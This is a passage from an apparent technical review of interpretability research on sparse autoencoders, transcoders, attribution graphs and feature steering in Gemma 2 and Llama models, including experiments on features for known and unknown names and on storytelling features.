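A map with one direction per concept has no entry for a circle. In the weekday example, it would list seven accurately labeled features, but a reader couldn't tell from the labels that the days form a cycle. Feature splitting is similar, but it produces narrower versions of one category rather than positions along a curve.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how this works in practice. A manifold is, roughly, a smooth curve or surface. They found such shapes for days, years, temperatures, ages and colours at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained five kinds of SAE on the same layer. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curve:

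- In compact capture, a small fixed set of features acts as coordinates for the whole curve.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own section, like the seven weekday features.
- In dilution, many features cover overlapping sections, with some duplication.

The SAEs mostly showed dilution, meaning that rebuilding a curve took many more features than the number of dimensions it occupies. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. On the temperature curve in Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end and a feature about extreme heat is active at the other.

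The labels of individual features may not show what the features have in common. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". It lists 23 SAE features that reconstruct the curve. Many have labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", but others have labels about human evolution, legal parties or the sides of triangles, and none of the labels mentions rhyme. Some of those other features may have been active for reasons unrelated to rhyme, since features can overlap.

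A good reply to all this is that a set of directions can still describe a curve. A circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to locate every point on it. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in this sense, but they object to the stronger claim that each concept has only one direction. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, even if it scatters a curve over many features. They suggest that this scattering could explain some of the differences Paulo and Belrose reported between SAEs trained from different random starts. A circle can be divided into sections in many equally good ways, so two SAEs could learn different features that describe the same circle.

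Researchers still have to work out which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity, using three features from each of the day, colour and temperature curves. Measures based on which features tend to be active together, or tend not to be, separated the three groups, but cosine similarity, which the 2024 search used, did not. Features for distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions, so the earlier search may well have missed some curves, although this test used only nine features.

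Applying the better measure to a whole SAE recovered the curves for temperature, colour and political bias. It also revealed a curve nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a measurement is in scientific text. The researchers treat such discoveries as hypotheses. They call regrouping SAE features a workaround because features that belong to several curves make the groups unreliable.

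The shape of a curve also matters for steering. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* compares two ways of moving Llama 3.1 8B's internal state from Monday to Friday. Following the circle shifted the model's probabilities from Monday through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. Moving in a straight line, as ordinary steering does, made the model predict words that were not days. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of that line would be about a fifth of the radius from the centre, far from any day.

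## Gemma 2: public feature maps and the features for known and unknown names

Marks and colleagues took the SAEs for their Gemma 2 2B circuits from Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind released this collection in 2024 because few groups outside industry could afford to train SAEs for every layer of a model that size. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reports that the project used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and stored more than 20 million gigabytes of activations.

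The collection covers all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and three layers of Gemma 2 27B. Each layer of the two smaller models has SAEs in two sizes for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, which makes 408 SAEs across the 68 layers. The smaller size has 16,384 features, and the larger has 65,536 for the 2B model and 131,072 for the 9B model. For a few layers the team also trained SAEs with up to about a million features, which brings the total to over 30 million features, though many of them probably overlap.

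### A threshold instead of the L1 penalty

As the earlier example showed, the L1 penalty pulls activations below their correct values. ReLU causes a related problem. Suppose the encoder's output for a "dog" feature is about 5 when a text mentions a dog and about 1 when it mentions a cat. ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged, so the feature is weakly active on cats. Lowering the feature's constant by 2 would fix that but would also reduce the activation on dogs from 5 to 3.

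Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each feature a separate threshold, θ, which the SAE learns during training. If z is the encoder's output for the feature, its activation is

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

With θ = 2, the activation is 5 on dogs and 0 on cats. They also replaced the L1 penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features. An activation of 5 now incurs the same penalty as an activation of 3, so shrinking it from 5 to 3 would not reduce the penalty.

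A small change in the threshold θ usually has no effect at any given token, so the ordinary gradient is zero and training cannot adjust θ. But the average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, because z is very close to θ at some of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient from those tokens alone. Raising θ turns the feature off at those tokens, which reduces the penalty by λ each time but may make the reconstruction worse. Training raises θ when the reduction in penalty is larger on average than the increase in reconstruction error, and lowers θ when it is smaller.

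They compared this design with two others on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. For the same number of active features, it gave better reconstructions than their earlier gated SAEs, and reconstructions at least as good as those of TopK SAEs, which keep only the K largest activations at each token. Five people rated 405 features and found all three kinds about equally interpretable. The new design produced a few features active on more than a tenth of all tokens. These were less interpretable but made up under 0.06% of the dictionary.

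The value of λ still has to balance sparsity against accuracy, so Lieberum and colleagues released several versions of each SAE, over 2,000 SAEs in total. At a given sparsity, reconstructions from larger dictionaries harmed the model's next-token predictions less. Reconstructions from residual stream SAEs harmed them more than those from the other SAEs, even though they left a similar share of the variance unexplained. This is probably because one MLP layer's output is a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it is a small error in the total. The SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on a multilingual dataset, perhaps because their training text was mostly English.

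### Llama Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and a Neuronpedia page

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, published a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. It has 256 dictionaries of 32,768 or 131,072 features, covering all 32 layers. Each layer has dictionaries for the three places that Gemma Scope covers, plus a transcoder, which predicts the MLP layer's output from its input. Gemma Scope includes transcoders only for the 2B model. They trained the Llama Scope dictionaries with the TopK rule, keeping 50 features per token, and then switched to a fixed threshold so that whether one feature is active no longer depends on the others. In a sample they checked by hand, about 10% of the features had no discernible pattern.

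Google has since released Gemma Scope 2 (2025) for the newer Gemma 3 models. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it provides SAEs and transcoders for the whole family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Neuronpedia has a page for each feature, such as feature 24,074 in an SAE for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small just before layer 8. The page begins with an automated explanation, "terms related to the act of cleaning", which GPT-4o mini wrote using OpenAI's 2023 prompt. It also lists the tokens that the feature promotes most, including "liness" (as in "cleanliness"), "cleaner", "ashore" and "linen". "Ashore" fits the phrase "washed ashore", which suggests that the feature is active on forms of "wash" as well as "clean". The feature is active on about one token in 3,800 (an activation density of 0.026%). The page also shows which coordinates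 of the residual stream contribute most to the feature's direction. The largest contributes only 0.5%, so the direction is spread over many coordinates.

Neuronpedia also shows the passages on which a feature is most active. They are worth comparing with the feature's explanation, because these explanations have the same weaknesses as the ones OpenAI produced for GPT-2 XL.

### Finding features for known and unknown names

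A model asked about an obscure basketball player may reply that it has no information, or it may make something up. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used Gemma Scope to look for features that activate differently for known and unknown names.

The researchers collected the names of almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the names in between. The unknown names are therefore mostly real names that the model has little information about. Some labels must be wrong, because a model can guess a song's genre without knowing the song.

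For each SAE feature, the researchers looked at the last token of the name and calculated

separation score = share of unknown names on which the feature is active − share of known names on which it is active

A feature active on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for players. The group calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs and ranked each feature by its lowest score, so a feature that works only for players would rank poorly. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of ordinary tokens. They took the top feature across all layers as the unknown-name feature and found a known-name feature by reversing the subtraction. Scores rose through the early layers and levelled off at around layer 9 of the 2B model.

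A small change to a name can change which of the two features is active. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature is active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature is active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Because the group selected features that worked on all four types of name, good results on those types are partly built in. A more independent test used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The group repeated the search on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope and included it in this test:

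| Model | Songs on which the unknown-name feature was active | Songs on which the known-name feature was active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

The difference was in the expected direction in all three models, but in both Gemma models the unknown-name feature was inactive on nearly half of the songs. Some of these songs may have titles that also occur in older text.

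A simpler explanation is that the features track how predictable the last token of a name is, since the end of a famous film title is easy to guess. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.067 between a feature's activation and the token's probability. They call these correlations negligible, but that seems too strong for the known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B, which had the highest one. This feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a feature that is nearly always zero cannot correlate strongly with a quantity that varies at every token. If it were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens on which it is active are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than average. The objection is weaker for the unknown-name feature, whose correlation was zero to three decimal places.

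### Refusals and made-up answers

The group found these features in the base models, which Google had trained only to predict text. Refusals come mainly from the chat versions, which Google trained further to answer questions and sometimes to decline them. Lieberum and colleagues had found evidence that a base model's features can carry over to the chat version. In Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained on the base version worked almost as well in the chat version as SAEs trained on the chat version itself.

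Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names of each type. They steered the model by adding one feature's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the question. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a standard phrase such as "I don't have access to real-time information". Steering with the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost 100% of the time for all four types. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it sometimes made the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have refused. For example, the model normally refused a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but made up details about him when steered.

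The added steering vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector, enough to disturb the model in almost any direction, so the group also steered with ten random SAE features at the same layer and strength as a control. The effect did not grow steadily with strength. Without steering, the model answered "Berlin, Germany" when asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it, was born. At a strength of 200 it answered that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about him. At 500, within the range used in the main experiment, it described him as a professional soccer player.

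In its other test, the group edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-name direction, and the model refused much less often. This adds nothing unusual to the activations, so it is better evidence that the chat model normally uses the direction when it refuses. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar but weaker results, except that steering with the known-name feature did not reduce refusals in Llama.

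### Attention to the name

Ferrando and colleagues propose that the features affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads extract facts from that token and copy them to the end of the prompt, where the model uses them to answer. For the player Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads, in layer 18, promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and another in layer 20 promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

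These later heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. The amount depends on how well a vector computed at the name, called its key, matches a vector computed at the end of the prompt. A feature at the name could therefore change the key and make the heads read more or less from it. When the researchers added the unknown-name feature at a name the model knew, attention to the name fell. When they added the known-name feature at an unknown name, attention rose. They then compared the average change across later heads with the change from each of ten random features, using 100 prompts and the same strength. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons were statistically significant:

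| Model | Known-name feature raised attention more | Unknown-name feature lowered attention more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B the top unknown-name feature failed this test, although the second-ranked one passed 9 of the 10 comparisons.

The experiments don't establish that the model refuses because its attention heads have retrieved too few facts, though that explanation is plausible. They show that steering changes attention and that stronger steering changes refusals. In the refusal experiment, the group also steered the tokens after the question, so the direction could have affected the answer without changing attention to the name. Restoring normal attention during steering and checking whether the refusals disappear would test the link directly.

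The group also looked for features that predict mistakes when the chat model does answer. In the first-generation Gemma 2B, they found one that is active on text such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". Its activation just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 73.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. AUROC is the chance that the feature correctly ranks a random wrong answer against a random right one.

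### Features for stories

Ferrando and colleagues steered with one feature at a time. Liu, Joshi and colleagues used the public SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to select hundreds or thousands of features related to storytelling and ablate them together (*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, October 2026).

The researchers scored how story-like a text is by averaging three ratings from 1 to 5: agency (the prominence of characters who experience and respond to events), event sequencing (how clearly the text orders those events) and world building (how vividly it creates a setting). A language model rated 13,530 short texts from 18 genres, and its ratings agreed well with human ones. The researchers then selected every SAE feature whose average activation on a text had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the text's overall score. This gave 695 features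 in GPT-2 Small, 2,529 in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama, less than 1% of each model's SAE features.

Ablating these features made next-token prediction worse, especially on stories. On 394 separate texts rated by people, the correlation between a text's score and the damage to prediction was 0.83 or higher in all three models. When random sets of the same number of features were ablated, the correlation was at most 0.07.

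The group also had Gemma and Llama write stories and explanations on 90 topics, and two other language models rated the results. GPT-2 Small could not write coherently enough to take part. These are the average changes in the ratings after ablation, with the average for ten random sets in brackets:

| Rating | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | −1.86 (−0.36) | −1.53 (−0.06) |
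| Event sequencing | −1.40 (−0.44) | −1.20 (−0.11) |
| World building | −1.27 (−0.36) | −1.03 (−0.05) |

When the researchers asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle, it normally wrote about a rider who swerves to avoid a car and hits a pothole. After they ablated only the features most closely related to agency, it wrote repair instructions instead.

Ablating the agency features lowered the event score of Gemma's stories by 1.96 points, more than ablating the event features did (1.55). Ablating the world-building features had no particular effect on world building. The results therefore do not show that the models represent agency, events and setting separately. Many of the selected features also have Neuronpedia explanations about grammar, such as "punctuation and sentence endings", so some of the effect may come from removing the usual style of stories.

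The random sets are also a weaker control than they look, because ablating them probably removes much less from the residual stream than ablating the same number of features that follow the story score. A feature whose average activation follows that score across thousands of short texts must be active fairly often, while a random SAE feature is usually active on very few tokens.

Results on standard tests suggest that the damage was at least partly specific to stories. On a test of choosing the sensible ending to a four-sentence story, Gemma normally scored 82.7% and Llama 85.0%. Ablating the selected features lowered Gemma's score by 9.1 percentage points more than ablating random ones did, and Llama's by 6.4 points more. On elementary science questions, ablating the selected features did no more harm than random ablation in either model. Although Liu and colleagues had selected the features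 using English texts, the ablation also hurt Gemma's story completion in Russian, Chinese and Hindi. In Llama, the difference from random ablation was significant only in English.

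## Gemma 2 2B: tracing an answer from feature to feature

Changing the name and story features changed what Gemma 2 wrote, but those experiments did not show which other features passed the effect on to the output. An attribution graph is meant to show these intermediate steps for a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens, and its edges give the direct effect of one node on another. Marks and colleagues had built similar circuits from SAE features, but they could only estimate the edges. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic calculate them exactly, though only for a substitute version of the model.

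### Transcoders

No single weight connects an SAE feature just before an MLP layer to one just after it. The first feature changes the inputs of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so its effect on the second depends on everything else in the text. For example, if the first feature adds 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron whose other inputs sum to −3, the neuron's output stays at zero, but if the other inputs sum to 1, the output rises by 2. According to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), researchers who trace such features end up with circuits too large to use, or cannot separate what happens on one text from what happens in general.

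They used transcoders instead. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it receives the MLP layer's input, x, and learns to produce the layer's output:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

ŷ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + sparsity penalty

A transcoder is, in effect, a much wider MLP layer with only a few units active at a time. Its features connect to features in other layers without passing through the original neurons. The weight between an earlier feature and a later one is the dot product of the earlier feature's column of W_d with the later feature's row of W_e. This weight is the same for every text, and only the earlier feature's activation varies. On three models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

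A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues mostly used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. This shortens the graphs, because models often repeat the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1.

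The disadvantage of cross-layer transcoders is their size, since each feature needs a separate output direction for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with two million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with five million features for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844 hours.

### Building the graph

The first step is to replace every MLP layer with its reconstruction and leave the attention layers unchanged, which produces a rough copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer research model. With their largest transcoder, which had ten million features, the copy chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. This was a fairly hard test because they had left out prompts on which the model was very confident.

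The researchers then adapt the copy to one prompt. They run the original model on that prompt and save its attention patterns, which record how much each head reads from each token, and the numbers by which its normalisation steps divide the residual stream. They hold both fixed in the copy and add error nodes, as Marks and colleagues did, so that it gives exactly the same output as the original. Because this match is built in, it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

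With attention and normalisation fixed, everything between two features is linear, and each edge is a simple product:

edge = a × w

Here a is the source feature's activation, and w is the amount that one unit of activation adds to the target's input, summed over all routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. As an invented two-dimensional example, suppose a "Texas" feature at the token "Dallas" has activation 6 and output direction (2, 0). An attention head at the token "is" turns (2, 0) into (1, 3) and reads from "Dallas" with a weight of 0.5, so it writes (0.5, 1.5) for each unit of activation. Normalisation divides this by 2, which gives (0.25, 0.75). If a "say Austin" feature has the encoder row (0.2, 0.6), then w = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, and the edge is 6 × 0.5 = 3.

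Apart from any constant, the target's input is the sum of its incoming edges:

| Source | Edge to "say Austin" |
| --- | --- |
| "Texas" feature | 3.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 2.4 |
| The token "Dallas" itself | 0.5 |
| Error node | −0.4 |
| Total | 5.5 |

If the feature's threshold is 4, an input of 5.5 activates it. Removing the Texas feature, whose edge supplies 3 of the 5.5 units, would lower the input to 2.5 and the activation all the way to zero. The size of an edge therefore doesn't directly predict the result of an ablation.

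The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so it needs pruning. The method ignores the signs of the edges, scales each node's incoming edges so that they sum to one, and measures a node's influence by adding up the strength of every path from it to the output. By default it keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence. That usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

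Finally, someone reads the features and groups those that play the same role. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completed with "DAG", three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered here, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one unit, called a supernode. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all their cases, and they admit that the grouping is somewhat subjective.

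### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two Anthropic research fellows, wrote circuit-tracer, an open-source version of the method that Anthropic released in May 2025. It came with per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and Neuronpedia announced cross-layer transcoders for both models in *The Residual Stream* that August. People can use the tool on Neuronpedia without writing code.

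Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, demonstrate it on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Gemma 2 2B can reach "Austin" by first identifying the state and then its capital, or it may simply have learned that Dallas and Austin go together. Anthropic had already reported a Texas step in its own models. The Gemma graph that accompanies the paper has 19 features in five labelled groups:

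| Label | Token | Number of features | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | "capital" | 5 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| State | "state" | 2 | 0, 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 6 | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| Preposition followed by place name | "is" | 2 | 18, 19 |
| Capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 4 | 7, 16, 17, 21 |

The word "Texas" does not appear in the prompt, but the Texas features are active at "Dallas". The one in layer 20 is also active at "is", where the model produces its answer.

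To test the Texas group, the researchers made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a California group. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas activations by −4, and set the California features to ten times their original value. This presumably means their value on the Oakland prompt, since ten times zero would change nothing. The probabilities of the next token changed as follows:

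| Next token | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 30.3% |
| San | Not in the top five | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |

The answer moved to the capital of the inserted state, while the probabilities of "not" and "the" hardly changed, so the intervention did more than disrupt the model. This is good evidence that Gemma can use a representation of the state to choose a capital. But the researchers changed both groups at once, so the figures don't show what suppressing Texas alone would do. They also report no comparison with random features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which groups features automatically, includes this comparison by also steering random sets with the same number of features in each layer.

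The prompt and the transcoders used in the demonstration are also unclear. The chart of probabilities has a differently worded prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The paper describes a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, but the linked graph on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page uses Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders, so the features in the first table may not be the ones that the researchers changed.

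The activations were also far outside their normal range. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative multiples too, and suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They add that a direct edge passes this test almost automatically, because the intervention repeats the linear calculation behind the edge, so the effects further downstream are the informative ones. Hanna and colleagues intervened in layers 16 to 21 with a procedure that prevents the MLP layers in that range from reacting to the change, so only the last four of Gemma's 26 layers could react.

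Gemma doesn't rely on the Texas step alone. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, compares attempts to replicate and extend the method. For the second wording of the prompt, it reports both the path through Texas and "shortcut" paths directly from Dallas to Austin. The shortcuts may be why "Austin" kept some of its probability after the intervention, though nobody has tested this.

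### Replications on other prompts

EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own versions of the method. Lindsey and colleagues report that these versions reproduced many of the original findings, with some uninterpretable parts and missing pieces. They also report that the mechanisms in small models were often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger Anthropic model.

One finding that carried over is that the model represents a concept separately from the language that expresses it. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" and found separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. The model normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their usual values, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

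In Llama 3.2 1B, features that track the ends of clauses help the model parse ambiguous openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The file is what the suspect changed if the sentence continues "he was arrested", but it is the subject of the next clause if the sentence continues "was discarded". Intervening on these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

Other graphs were harder to interpret. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some features were active only for years ending near 11, and promoted larger numbers while suppressing smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. For words that rhyme with "bent", models seemed to combine features for endings such as "-nt" and "-en" with a dedicated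 "-ent" feature. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models combine such rough rules or whether the transcoders had split one feature into several.

Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds in general. Lindsey and colleagues suggest merging graphs from many prompts, but combining them into a single account of a task is still an open problem.

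### Unexplained attention

Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why. In the Dallas example, it can show information about Texas reaching "is", but not why the attention heads at "is" read from "Dallas".

For some prompts, this leaves out the whole explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that an attention head selected that word because it followed the earlier "Aunt". Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem, since the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the prompt but not how it identified B as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many such cases. The graphs would also omit the effect that Ferrando and colleagues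 found, in which features for known and unknown names changed how much later heads attended to a name.

According to the original study, attention was not the interesting part of the examples it used. Choosing such examples is reasonable for a demonstration but limits where the method applies. OpenMOSS, another research group, has since extended the method by replacing the attention layers as well as the MLP layers with interpretable components, and Neuronpedia has redrawn the Dallas graph this way. The new components are also approximations, so the extended graphs need the same tests of faithfulness.

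The graphs also omit inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain a made-up answer, a researcher would need to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but the standard graph doesn't include them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin".

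### Influence from error nodes

The method traces the effects of error nodes but not what produced them, so they remain unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of each important node's input comes from other kinds of node.

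On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", per-layer transcoders for the 18-layer model had a completeness score of 0.78 but a replacement score of only 0.37, meaning that nearly two-thirds of the influence on the answer came from error nodes. Cross-layer transcoders raised completeness to 0.80 and replacement to 0.61. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a completeness score of 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The models and prompts differ, so comparing these scores doesn't directly measure progress.

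Lindsey and colleagues say that many cases have too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. A high replacement score also doesn't guarantee that the transcoders can replace the MLP layers. When the reviewers trained GPT-2's transcoders further to match the model's final predictions, the KL divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore classifies the score as a measure of reconstruction. It argues that a good replacement should explain the behaviour on its own and respond to interventions as the original model does.

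### Whether the model uses the same steps

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP layer's output without computing it in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this mismatch on the 18-layer model by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of the ablation, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which.

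They also made the same changes to the adapted copy and the original model, and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the changes in the two models' activations pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then grew with every layer, and larger dictionaries did not fix this. A short path in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long one. However, the cross-layer transcoder's short paths are not automatically more faithful. On the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other across layers. If the model does this, the simpler cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model reaches the answer.

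Arithmetic is a harder case to judge. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers on a helix, but attribution graphs for addition contain lookup features instead, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues give this as an example of transcoders "shattering" a geometric structure. But the lookup features have another possible explanation. Suppose a feature's input is a sum of one amount for each number being added. Then

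input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

because both sides contain the same four amounts. A feature that is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, with a threshold of zero, must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore go directly from the separate numbers to "the sum is 5", so some intermediate step is necessary. The same limit applies to the model's own neurons, so features like these need not be an artefact of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues think that their features show high- and low-precision versions of the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, which would make the two accounts partly compatible.

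Finding the same steps with a different method would be better evidence that they belong to the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), described in a later section, repeats one of Anthropic's case studies with ordinary neurons and gets similar results. This does not settle whether circuits in general belong to the model, and researchers have since tested them more severely with adversarial ablations, also covered later. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) argue that the field has no way to tell whether a circuit is a property of the model or of the method that found it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, one mathematical summary of how activations change from layer to layer is a property of the model itself, but this summary does not break the computation into parts that people can read.

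## Gemma 2 under steering tests: how much a feature changes the response

Steering changed Gemma 2's answers about Dallas and about unknown basketball players, but researchers had searched for features that suited those experiments, so the results don't show how often an ordinary feature from a public map changes the text as its label suggests. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested this on hundreds or thousands of features at a time, mostly from Gemma Scope.

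### Strength and fluency

Steering usually adds αw, the feature's direction times a chosen strength, to the residual stream vector x at each token. Some features normally have much larger activations than others, so Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, set α to a steering factor times the feature's highest recorded activation. If that activation is 60 and the factor is 0.8, α is 48. Another option, called clamping, holds the feature's activation at a fixed value c. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this by editing the SAE's activations, decoding them and adding back the reconstruction error, which amounts to replacing x with

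x + (c − f)w

where f is the feature's current activation. With c at 100, clamping adds 100w at a token where the feature is inactive, but only 70w where its activation is already 30.

Steering that is too weak has no visible effect, and steering that is too strong makes the text incoherent. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) show this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* with a Gemma 2 feature that promotes forms of the word "hair". Given the prompt "She saw a", the model wrote about a woman in black clothes when steered weakly and a girl whose hair was a mess when steered more strongly. At the highest strength, it just repeated "hair".

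Wu and colleagues found that, with every method they tested, stronger steering made responses less relevant to the user's instruction. In later layers, stronger steering generally continued to make the concept being steered more prominent, but in earlier layers the concept became more prominent only up to a point and then less so.

### AxBench

AxBench is a benchmark for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma 2 9B (layers 20 and 31). For each layer, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 feature labels from Neuronpedia and treated each label as a concept, so every concept already had an SAE feature. GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses containing each concept, and the researchers added 72 ordinary responses without it. Methods other than SAEs could learn from these examples.

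The detection test measures how well a method separates new passages that contain the concept from passages that don't. Some of the passages without the concept use a related word in a different sense. The score is the AUROC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

For the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions while the researchers steered it towards the concept. They chose the best of 14 steering factors on five of the instructions and scored the answers to the other five. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

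score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

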